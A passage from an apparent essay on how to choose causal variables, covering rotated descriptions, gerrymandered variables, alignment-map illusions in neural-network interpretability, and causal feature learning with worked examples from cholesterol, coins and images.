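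The answer then depends on the choice of actions, and we may not be able to determine that choice by looking inside the system. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a box of linked arms and hinges that can move in only four independent ways. We could describe its state by the horizontal and vertical position of a hinge and two angles, or by many other sets of four numbers. Which of these numbers a knob sets depends on the description, even for someone who can see all the parts. We could instead treat the knobs as the only causal variables, but we would then give up on a causal understanding of what happens in the box.

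One could also accept both descriptions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) defines when one model is an exact transformation of another, which requires matching their interventions as well as their variables. When this condition holds, both are causal models of the same system. By that standard, C and D are as valid as causal variables as P₁ and P₂, as long as we specify which actions count as interventions on them.

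### Location, independent noise and sparsity

An obvious physical reason to prefer the positions is that P₁ and P₂ belong to separate regions of space, whereas C and D each depend on both positions. Changing C without changing D requires moving both particles at the same instant by coordinated amounts. Spirtes grants that no mechanism could do this reliably, because it would need a signal faster than light.

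He doesn't think this settles the matter for causal inference in general. A model's predictions about an intervention apply even if the intervention happens by accident, and people seldom know beforehand whether a law or a drug will change just one variable. A drug might well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. Many variables also have no separate locations. Gross domestic product and inflation, for example, are properties of the same economy, so location gives no reason to prefer them to a mixture of the two.

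The test of independent disturbances, which the philosopher David Danks suggested, favours P₁ and P₂ over C and D, but other pairs pass it too. The sum P₁ + P₂ and the difference P₁ − P₂ have a covariance of var(P₁) − var(P₂), which is zero because P₁ and P₂ have equal variance. With normal distributions, this makes the sum and difference independent. The same is true of any other pair we get by rotating the axes. Spirtes points out that in linear systems with normal distributions, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the Markov assumption.

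Other distributions give the test more power. Suppose each particle is at 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum and the difference are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because a sum of 2 forces the difference to be 0. Independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits data into independent sources, uses such dependencies to find the original axes, but it considers only weighted sums. Spirtes gives an example with two independent binary variables, which we restate here with coins. Suppose we toss two fair coins and let "mismatch" be 1 if they land differently and 0 otherwise. Mismatch is independent of each coin, and mismatch together with either coin determines the other coin. Any two of these three variables are therefore independent and together describe the tosses. Changing mismatch means turning over the second coin if we hold the first fixed, or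 the first if we hold the second fixed. A model that contains only mismatch does not determine which coin is turned over.

Independence also depends on how the population arose. If someone had placed the particles so that C and D were independent with equal variances, P₁ and P₂ would have a correlation of −0.8. The test would then favour C and D, although the particles would respond to pushes exactly as before.

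Casini and colleagues use independent components more narrowly, to detect aggregates such as total cholesterol. Suppose researchers measure the total, Disease 1 (which depends on HDL) and Disease 2 (which depends on LDL). The two diseases are independent, but among people with the same total they become dependent, so a standard search method will wrongly identify both diseases as causes of total cholesterol. A real effect of the two diseases would normally have some random variation of its own, but all the variation in total cholesterol comes from the sources that drive HDL and LDL, which also affect the diseases. Under Casini and colleagues' assumptions, this pattern shows that the total is an aggregate. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, which include independent noise for every variable that isn't an aggregate. Recovering the components also requires distributions that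 are not normal.

Sparsity, the preference for few arrows, favours A → B over its translation into a loop. It doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions of the particles, since neither graph has an arrow. A strong enough preference for sparsity can also remove the causal relation we wanted to study. In the example where B = 3A + e_B, we could replace B with B − 3A. Once the system settles, the new variable equals e_B, which is independent of A and doesn't respond to it. The new graph has no arrows and is correct for its variables, but A's effect on B is now part of the new variable's definition. Independent component analysis has the same tendency, returning e_A and e_B when applied to A and B.

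### Rotating a layer of a network

Spirtes's translation has an exact counterpart in neural networks. Suppose a layer computes h = W₁x and the next computes y = W₂h, with nothing but matrix multiplication in between. Choose any rotation R, multiply the first matrix by R, and multiply the second by its inverse, Rᵀ. The output doesn't change:

$$y = W_2 h = (W_2 R^{\top})(R W_1 x)$$

The second network's hidden coordinates are mixtures of the first's, as C and D are mixtures of the positions. Overwriting one coordinate in the second network corresponds to changing several in the first. Comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two networks, so their behaviour gives no reason to treat either set of coordinates as the variables. The same is true if R is replaced by any other invertible matrix.

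Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which breaks this symmetry. A common choice replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the network computes. Only reordering the neurons or multiplying each by a positive constant can be undone after this function without changing the result. Researchers call the neuron axes in such a layer a privileged basis, because the network's computation treats them differently from other axes.

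In a transformer, the privileged basis lies inside the blocks that apply such functions. The residual stream is closer to the linear case because the blocks read from it and write to it through matrices. Apart from some details of how the network rescales the stream, we could rotate it and adjust those matrices to compensate. Training may still favour some axes, since common training procedures adjust the step size for each weight separately.

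A privileged basis identifies the quantities on which the nonlinear function acts one at a time, but each neuron isn't necessarily a good variable for explaining what the network does. For example, a polysemantic neuron lies on a privileged axis but is a poor candidate for the cause of a refusal. The next layer's weights also combine the neurons' activations, so the variable that matters in later layers may be a weighted sum of many of them.

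Nor does the lack of a privileged basis make every direction arbitrary. If we rotate the activation h and a probe's weights w together, the reading w·h stays the same. The probe measures the same quantity in both networks. What remains open is which other quantities belong in the set, and this affects what it means to change the reading. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are two coordinates of an activation, and C is the reading of a probe with weights 2 and 1. There are many ways to raise C by 1:

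| Quantity held fixed | Change in P₁ | Change in P₂ | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | +2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| P₂ | +1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| P₁ | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| P₁ − 2P₂ (perpendicular to C) | +2/5 | +1/5 | +4/5 |

Each of these four edits raises C by 1 and leaves its companion variable unchanged, but their effects will differ if later layers respond to D. The last row is the usual edit, which adds a multiple of the probe's own weights. A claim about the effect of a direction is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies what she held fixed.

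Sparsity can help to choose a set of variables. Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network, for example, has a linear hidden layer. With the neurons as variables, the graph needs six arrows, because both inputs affect both neurons and both neurons affect the answer. If the axes are rotated back by 20 degrees, each hidden variable depends on only one input, and the graph needs four arrows. With the sum and difference of the neurons as variables, it needs five, because only the sum affects the answer. The rotated axes give the sparsest of these graphs, and they also fit the hypothesis of one variable per input. In a large network, though, nobody can count the arrows for every possible set of axes.

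The test for aggregates works poorly inside a neural network. Total cholesterol can be recognized as an aggregate because it has no random variation of its own. But in a network, the weights and earlier activations determine every later activation, so no neuron after the input has random variation of its own, even if it is an ordinary effect rather than an aggregate.

Sparse autoencoders choose among equivalent descriptions using a statistical criterion that resembles independent component analysis. They are trained to find directions along which few latents are active at a time, which is different from having few arrows in a causal graph. Rotating the activations and the dictionary together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty on the latent values, so the method relies on how the activations are distributed over the training text and doesn't need a privileged basis. Even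 if training runs with different random seeds agreed on the directions, a different body of text could favour others, just as a differently prepared population of particles could favour C and D. The network's weights and its response to any given edit would be the same in both cases.

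## Gerrymandered and disjunctive variables

Rotating a set of variables keeps all the information in them. A researcher can also define a single new variable to fit a result she already has. Suppose a car won't start if its tank is empty or its battery is dead, and let X be 1 if either is the case and 0 otherwise. X is a disjunctive variable, because its value 1 means "A or B". Every way of setting X to 1 stops the car from starting, so X has an unambiguous effect on starting, unlike total cholesterol's effect on heart disease in version 1. But a driver who knows only that X is 1 can't tell whether to buy petrol or a battery.

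We could widen X to include a lost key, a broken starter motor and everything else that stops a car. X would then match the effect perfectly, but only because we grouped its values by that match. "The car didn't start because something stopped it" is true but explains almost nothing. Philosophers call such variables gerrymandered, after electoral districts drawn to produce a result. A second effect can show that a variable is gerrymandered. A dead battery puts out the headlights but an empty tank does not, so the effect of X on the headlights is ambiguous.

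### The variables problem

Under Woodward's interventionism, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some background circumstances. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the theory has no effective constraints on variables. In the version she discusses, a variable needs only to have two or more values. She argues that this undermines the theory's account of why a high-level explanation is sometimes better than a detailed one.

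That account relies mainly on proportionality, the requirement that a cause be "just enough" for its effect. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have crashed at any speed over 30. One explanation uses a variable with the values "over 30" and "30 or less". Another uses a variable with only the values 50 and 20. The first seems better, since the crash didn't depend on the speed being exactly 50. But the second variable fits the effect just as closely, because the car crashes at 50 and not at 20. Franklin-Hall concludes that proportionality, read literally, cannot choose between levels.

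One repair is to require that a variable's values cover every possibility. Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality then favours explanations so abstract that they are nearly vacuous, such as the explanation that "something" stopped the car. She also argues that balancing this requirement against stability still does not favour the explanations scientists give. In her view, every theory of causal explanation has to deal with this problem.

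Philosophers accept some constraints on variables. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* lists exclusivity, which is already part of the definition of a variable, and exhaustivity, which means that the values leave out no possible alternative. Both depend on what we treat as possible. A variable for the colour of a bell pepper might have to cover the whole visible spectrum, or only the colours that peppers can have. Some philosophers add that a model should represent only serious possibilities. Otherwise, the Queen's failure to water a stranger's plants counts as a cause of the plants' death. But if people decide which possibilities are serious, what caused a particular event depends partly on their decisions.

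Exhaustivity excludes the variable with only the values 50 and 20, because the car could have been going at 40, but it doesn't exclude disjunctive variables. Any condition, however odd, and its absence are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so X, with the values "empty tank or dead battery" and "neither", passes both tests. Independent fixability rules out a model that contains X, the tank and the battery together, but it doesn't determine which of the three to remove.

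### A variable that blocks every intervention

A gerrymandered variable can cause trouble even if nobody proposes it as an explanation. *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* (Hoffmann-Kolss 2023) shows how such a variable can interfere with the definition of an intervention. Under that definition, an intervention on X must not be correlated with any cause of Y that bypasses X. Suppose a researcher gives someone a painkiller to find out whether headaches cause a rash. If the person is allergic to apples, giving the painkiller with apple juice would spoil the experiment, because the juice could cause a rash whether or not the person has a headache.

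Now let V be 1 if the person consumes apples or does not take the painkiller, and 0 otherwise. If headaches have no effect on the rash, the possibilities are:

| Apples | Painkiller | V | Rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |

V counts as a cause of the rash because, if someone has taken the painkiller, eating an apple changes V from 0 to 1 and brings on the rash. (Hoffmann-Kolss uses someone who has not taken it, but V is already 1 for that person.) V is partly defined by the painkiller and therefore correlated with it, so giving the painkiller is no longer a proper intervention on the headache. We can construct the same kind of variable for any other way of changing the headache. No intervention on the headache is then possible, so headaches cannot cause the rash, whatever the facts are.

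Ignoring correlations that hold purely for logical reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher must also hold other causes of the rash fixed, and V is one of them. If she starts in the first row and gives the painkiller, V falls to 0. To keep V at 1, she has to feed the person an apple, which causes a rash. Headaches now seem to affect the rash, although the two are unrelated.

Banning disjunctive variables would exclude too much. "Apples or apple products" is a sensible disjunction, since both contain the substances that cause the reaction. Any property can also be rewritten as a disjunction, since eating an apple is the same as eating an apple with chocolate or eating one without. Hoffmann-Kolss would exclude only variables whose values combine causal powers that are too different. This rule keeps the apple variable and removes V, but applying it requires knowing what apples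 and painkillers do. Researchers often lack the equivalent knowledge about a neural network, for example when they look for a concept such as deception, which may itself be disjunctive.

David Lewis ranked properties by naturalness, which doesn't depend on the effect under study. The perfectly natural properties are those in the fundamental laws of nature, and other properties are less natural the more logical operations it takes to construct them. Woodward does not require variables to be natural or otherwise "metaphysically portentous", a phrase Franklin-Hall quotes. Hoffmann-Kolss describes Woodward's approach as pragmatic because the purpose of the inquiry guides the choice of variables, and the metaphysical structure of the properties is secondary at best.

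Woodward's tests suggest another reason not to rely on naturalness. Total cholesterol can pass them for one disease and fail them for another, but a single ranking of variables by naturalness would give it the same place in both studies. The ranking also offers little practical help with variables like unemployment and inflation, which are both very far from fundamental physics. In a network, the closest thing to a perfectly natural property may be the activation of a single neuron, but single neurons are often polysemantic.

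### Alignment maps without limits

A researcher who uses distributed alignment search can gerrymander a variable without meaning to, because the procedure searches for a rotation that makes swaps have the effects her hypothesis predicts. The theory behind the method, causal abstraction, does not require the map to be a rotation. It says that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match interventions on the corresponding parts of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the alignment map to be any invertible function on each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, for swaps between inputs, under five assumptions:

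- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose there are four inputs and the algorithm has one internal variable. The map gives the four activations the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable. Copying it from input 3 into a run on input 1 gives (3, 1), a code that no input produces. The map must turn this code back into an activation, and we are free to choose which. The algorithm predicts some answer for this swap, so we choose an activation that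 leads to that answer, which exists by the third assumption. We do the same for the other eleven mixed codes.

Every swap now has the predicted effect, but only because the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only turns the chosen activation into an answer. The full proof extends this construction to countably many inputs and several layers, which is possible because there are uncountably many activation vectors.

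Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second assumption if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. The theorem shows that a map exists but not that it can be learned from data, so they also trained maps using reversible neural networks of various sizes.

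Sutter and colleagues first returned to Geiger and colleagues' task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. When they used rotations to look for the expected variables in a trained network, the fit fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network represents these variables mainly in earlier layers. The fall disappeared when they used a non-linear map. But the most complex map also reached an accuracy of over 80% on a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and uses it later, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was too small to learn this algorithm.

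The second task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob were at the bar, and Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is Ann. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million or more learned the task, but non-linear maps could fit the algorithm to models of every size. The fit was perfect at every size when the weights were random, and after full training it was worse for the two smallest models. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

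### Illusory subspaces

Restricting the map to rotations rules out lookup tables of this kind, but a linear subspace can be gerrymandered too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, build an example from two perpendicular directions. The disconnected direction varies with the property of interest but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but doesn't vary with the property. They combine them in equal parts:

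$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5):

| What the swap copies from the source | Hidden activations after the swap | Output |
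|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The reading along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the reading along v is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. The swap closes this gap by adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change to h₁ doesn't affect the output, but the change to h₂ raises it by 4. The swap therefore takes information from a neuron that can't affect the output and sends it through one that normally carries no information.

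Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, using the task with the two names. They trained a direction for the order of the names on the 3,072 hidden neurons of one block. The block's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. Swapping along the learned direction reduced the log-odds by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Swapping all 3,072 neurons slightly increased the log-odds. In the residual stream, swapping along a learned direction reduced the log-odds by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the disconnected part.

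In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a team that includes developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, the direction everyone accepts, also seems to fail the test of removing the disconnected part. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a swap along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

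That figure depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Swapping the contents of a subspace requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but here it removes the loss. The test still fails to distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network, because the connected part of v also lies along (0, 2, 1), and swapping along that direction gives 5 too.

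Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2, swapping along the suspect direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that the log-odds measure can show a 50% effect when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so three contributions of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

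We cannot tell from the toy network whether v is an illusion. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, a rotation of its hidden layer gives v the role of h₃ and turns the other two axes into a disconnected and a dormant direction. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the network. Another possible explanation is that the block contains two real pathways that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would be true of so many blocks.

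Later work suggests that a successful swap is less decisive than it seemed. Sutter and colleagues cite a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of the same network. They also report that Jørgensen and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, attribute part of the disagreement about illusions to different definitions of causation.

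### Which restrictions help

Requiring a linear map excludes the lookup tables but not Makelov and colleagues' direction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which makes rotations look more trustworthy than the non-linear maps. But a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, so rotations may also supply part of the answer.

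A transformer's blocks read the residual stream through matrices, which gives some reason to assume that variables are linear, but the blocks also contain non-linear functions, so later computation need not depend on a linear variable. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation can still handle these cases if the subspace is large enough to contain the whole curve, since swapping the plane of the circle also swaps the day. The linearity assumption is a more serious limitation in cases like the recurrent networks in which Csordás and colleagues (2024) found fundamentally non-linear representations of sequences.

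Limiting the number of dimensions does little by itself to exclude gerrymandered variables. The proof of Sutter and colleagues' theorem gives each of the algorithm's variables a single coordinate, and the illusory direction is also one-dimensional. Yet a limit of one dimension would exclude the circle of weekdays. The main reasons for preferring small subspaces are that they are easier to find and interpret.

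A preference for simple maps is better justified, because a complicated map can itself do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In the same Pythia model, a map with eight layers fitted the algorithm from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers fitted it perfectly only later. So we can learn something about the network from how complex a map must be to fit. Preferring simplicity would also allow moderately non-linear variables. But nobody has a principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and probing researchers have argued about the same trade-off without resolving it. The illusory direction also passes this test, since (1, 1, 0) is about as simple as a direction can be.

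Generalisation to new inputs has the strongest justification, because a causal claim covers interventions that nobody has tried yet. It doesn't exclude non-linear variables in principle. Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names absent from its training data, and it scored low. But in their main experiments, such maps succeeded on new examples even in networks with random weights, so an ordinary held-out test set is too weak a test. A map may also fail on new names only because it had too few examples to learn from. Generalisation also doesn't exclude the illusory direction in the toy network, because the swap gives the source's value for every pair of inputs.

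Two further checks would catch some of what these restrictions miss. A researcher can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the scores are similar, the original score is not evidence that training produced the variable. She can also check whether the variable predicts outputs that she did not use to fit the map, since there is no particular reason to expect this of a variable constructed to fit one output.

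## How causal feature learning builds macro-variables

People proposed most of the variables discussed so far, such as a doctor's total, a probe's labels or a hypothesis for distributed alignment search, and tested them afterwards. Causal feature learning instead starts from micro-variables and an effect, estimates how each micro-state influences the effect, and gives the same value to all micro-states with the same influence. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) introduced the method for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, where the micro-variables are pixels and the effect is some behaviour of a person, animal or machine that sees the image.

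### Grouping states by their effects

In their main example, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. If the first lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it has a horizontal bar. A behaviour T, such as the firing of a neuron, depends on the horizontal bar and directly on the first coin. T always occurs when the image has a horizontal bar and the first coin lands heads. It occurs about two times in three with only the horizontal bar, one time in three with only heads on the first coin, and never when both are absent.

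The vertical bar has no effect on T, but it predicts T in naturally occurring images because it indicates how the first coin landed. If someone pastes in an image instead, the first coin is as likely to be heads as tails, whatever the image contains. For an image without a horizontal bar, the probability of T is then 1/6, halfway between 0 and 1/3.

| Image contains | Probability of T if the image occurs naturally | Probability of T if someone inserts the image |
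|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

Each column of probabilities sorts the images in its own way. In the observational partition, two images i and i′ belong to the same class if and only if P(T | i) = P(T | i′). In the causal partition, they belong together if and only if P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(i′)). The two probabilities differ only in how they weight the hidden causes h:

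$$P(T \mid i) = \sum_h P(T \mid i, h)\,P(h \mid i), \qquad P(T \mid do(i)) = \sum_h P(T \mid i, h)\,P(h)$$

Here the observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The macro-variable C is the label of an image's causal class, which in this example is whether the image has a horizontal bar. The method finds C without bars being specified in advance. The definitions assume that T comes after the image and that the image contains no record of T, so T cannot affect the image.

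Chalupka and colleagues define a second variable, the spurious correlate, which distinguishes the observational classes within a causal class. In the example, it is the vertical bar. Together the two variables contain all the information the image has about T, and no simpler variable does. But they don't always separate cause from correlation. Suppose an image can only be all black or all white, and it both affects T and shares a hidden cause with T. There is only one distinction to make between images, so C reflects both the effect and the confounding.

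### The cholesterol states

In the cholesterol example, the micro-states are the four combinations of HDL and LDL. For each combination, the table gives the probability of each disease when someone sets that combination, and a letter for the resulting causal class.

| HDL | LDL | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.4 (a) | 0.1 (a) | 0.2 (a) |
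| Low | High | 0.8 (b) | 0.3 (b) | 0.2 (a) |
| High | Low | 0.1 (c) | 0.3 (b) | 0.9 (b) |
| High | High | 0.3 (d) | 0.8 (c) | 0.9 (b) |

Version 1 gives four different probabilities and therefore four classes. Total cholesterol fails as a macro-variable here because it would put 0.8 and 0.1 under one value. Version 2 gives three classes, which are exactly low, medium and high total cholesterol. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) uses the same example but instead starts with total cholesterol as a proposed grouping, then rejects it for the same reason as in Version 1.

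A variable built this way has well-defined interventions. To set C to c, an experimenter can produce any micro-state in class c, since they all have the same effect.

This guarantee covers only the effect the researcher chose. For Disease 1, the same four states form two classes, one for each level of HDL. If she takes both diseases together as the effect in version 2, the four states form four separate classes again. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, accepts that the variables depend on the chosen effect and rejects the idea of one true set. He suggests that the human visual system tracks faces, but an insect may have more use for brightness, edges and motion.

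The classes do not depend on the coordinates we use for the micro-states. A researcher who records the sum and difference of LDL and HDL still has four states, with the same effects as before, so she gets the same classes. In this respect the method avoids the problem of equivalent descriptions. But it returns a list of classes, and dividing that list into separate variables is a further step.

Grouping states by their effects doesn't prevent disjunctive variables either. If the only effect considered is whether the car starts, an empty tank and a dead battery go into the same class, which is too coarse to help a driver who needs to know which one it is. Adding the headlights to the effect separates them. Unlike the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof, though, these classes are based on what the system itself does in each state.

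### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal partition directly would require an experiment on every micro-state, and a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Observational data is usually easier to get than experimental data, and the Causal Coarsening Theorem describes when observations can replace most of the experiments.

One partition is a coarsening of another if we can get it by merging classes of the other. In the bars example, we get the causal partition by merging the first two observational classes into one class and the last two into another. According to the theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. When it is, states with different effects look different in the observational data, although states with the same effect may too.

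An exception requires confounding that exactly hides a difference between effects. Suppose state a leads to T with probability 0.5, whatever the hidden cause. State b leads to T with probability 0.6 when the hidden cause is present and 0.2 when it is absent. If the hidden cause is present half the time, setting b gives T a probability of 0.4, so the effects of a and b differ. Now let r be the share of naturally occurring b states in which the hidden cause is present. The observed probability of T is

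$$P(T \mid b) = 0.2 + 0.4r$$

This equals 0.5 only if r is exactly 0.75. At any other value, the observations distinguish a from b.

Chalupka states the theorem for a discrete micro-variable I, a discrete effect T and a discrete hidden common cause H. The theorem fixes the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups i and i′ together if P(i | h) = P(i′ | h) for every h. Among all joint distributions with these two partitions, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition in all but a set of measure zero.

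A set of "measure zero" has no volume. We can treat a joint distribution as a list of probabilities, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The exceptions must satisfy a polynomial equation, like the one that requires r to be 0.75, and the solutions to that equation have no volume, just as a line in a square has no area. Exceptions are still possible, and Chalupka and colleagues construct some.

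Near-exceptions do have volume, and they matter when data is limited. If r is 0.74, the observed probabilities are 0.5 and 0.496, and telling them apart would take over a hundred thousand observations of each state. A researcher with less data would probably merge the two states, even though their effects are 0.5 and 0.4.

The theorem is also weaker than its 2014 version, which held the observational partition fixed and claimed that almost all distributions with that partition satisfy the coarsening relation. Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding an error in that version. The example suggests that the claim fails because one equation is enough to make a and b look alike, but a second is needed to make their effects equal. Among distributions in which a and b look alike, those with equal effects are therefore rare.

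Chalupka deals with this by assuming that nature contains causal macro-variables, so that states can have the same effect for a reason. He acknowledges that two equal probabilities also have measure zero. If a researcher already thinks there is a real chance that a and b are causally the same, finding that they look alike is strong evidence that they are, but that starting assumption doesn't come from the theorem. Version 2 of the cholesterol example depends on the same kind of equality. Standard methods for inferring causal graphs rule it out as a coincidence, while causal feature learning treats it as the sign of a macro-variable.

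The number of experiments the theorem saves depends on the confounding. In the bars example, four experiments are enough, one for each observational class. If every image had its own relation to the hidden causes, each might form its own observational class. The theorem would still be true, but the researcher would have to experiment on every image.

### The procedure

Chalupka illustrates the algorithm with an invented study of whether the main colour of people's surroundings affects the electrical conductance of their skin. Climate confounds the relation, because people at low latitudes have higher conductance and also see more warm colours. The study describes colour by its hue, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, with red at 0. The procedure has five steps:

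1. Estimate the conditional distribution. A neural network learns from observational data how likely each level of conductance is for each hue.
2. Cluster the hues by these estimates. The result is four ranges of 90 degrees each, in which the true probabilities of above-average conductance are 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5.
3. Test one representative of each class. The simulated experiment sets the hue to 36, 100, 195 and 320 degrees, and conductance is above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 trials out of 25.
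4. Merge the classes with similar results. The first joins the fourth, and the second joins the third.
5. Train a classifier on the merged labels, so that it can assign new micro-states to a class.

The macro-variable is whether the hue is reddish. Step 4 removes the distinction between warm and cool colours, which was also in the observational data, because it came only from the climate.

Two of these steps involve choices that the theorem doesn't settle. The second and third hues gave 1 and 6 positive trials out of 25, although the true probability is 0.1 for both, so someone has to decide how similar two estimates must be to count as the same. A strict threshold keeps distinctions that come from noise, and a loose one merges states with different effects. The number of clusters is also unknown in advance. Chalupka recommends starting with too many, since the algorithm can merge them later.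 But merging can't repair a cluster that contains states from two true classes. In a run with six clusters of hues, one contained hues from both sides of a true boundary.

For images there is a further product, the manipulator. It changes an image as little as possible to move it into a chosen class k:

$$M(i, k) = \arg\min_{i' :\, C(i') = k} d(i, i')$$

Here d measures the distance between images. Choosing the nearest image is meant to leave everything else unchanged, including the spurious correlate, but the manipulator includes no test of whether it does. The result also depends on d, and therefore on the coordinates, although the classes depend on neither.

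To train the manipulator, researchers use it to alter some images. They then test the altered images on the real system, add the results to the data and retrain the classifier. Each round corrects cases in which the classifier wrongly predicted that a change would have an effect.

### Two experiments with images

Chalupka and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated images of the bars, with random noise in about 3% of the pixels. They used the theorem to label the observational data and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The share of the manipulator's changes that failed to alter the behaviour as intended fell from almost 40% at first to about 6% after 20 rounds. By then the manipulator was adding and removing horizontal bars and leaving the vertical ones unchanged, although both kinds of bar predicted the behaviour.

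The second experiment used handwritten digits and human judges. Ten networks, one for each digit, learned to change images so that people would start or stop seeing that digit. In each round, every network altered 1,000 images. Five people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each image, and the majority decided its label. The failure rate fell over successive rounds, while the changes grew larger because turning a 9 into a 0 means redrawing whole strokes.

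The first experiment tests the whole method, but on a system built to have a macro-variable. The second tests only the manipulator. People had already labelled the original digits after being shown them, so the data came from interventions and had no confounding to remove. The macro-variable is also close to a restatement of the effect. If people see every image as either a 7 or not a 7, the two causal classes are the images they call a 7 and the images they don't.

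### When the effect is not specified

In both experiments, the effect was a single yes-or-no variable that the researchers had chosen. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extended the method to cases where the effect also consists of micro-variables. It groups the outcomes as well as the causes. Two outcomes j and j′ belong together if every intervention makes them equally likely:

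$$P(j \mid do(i)) = P(j' \mid do(i)) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Taken literally, this separates two outcomes that differ only in how common they are. Before merging clusters of outcomes, the algorithm in Chalupka's thesis rescales their probabilities, so a small cluster can join a larger one that depends on the causes in the same way.

The 2016 paper tests the extension on a simulated brain recording of 100 model neurons. Images with a horizontal bar make half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse, with probability 0.8. Images with a vertical bar make the same half fire in a rhythm of 30 cycles per second, also with probability 0.8. The other half do not respond to the images, but half the time they fire in a rhythm of their own. Chalupka and colleagues generated 10,000 images, a quarter with each bar alone, a quarter with both and a quarter with neither. They shuffled the order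 of the neurons in the recordings, so the two halves were no longer visible.

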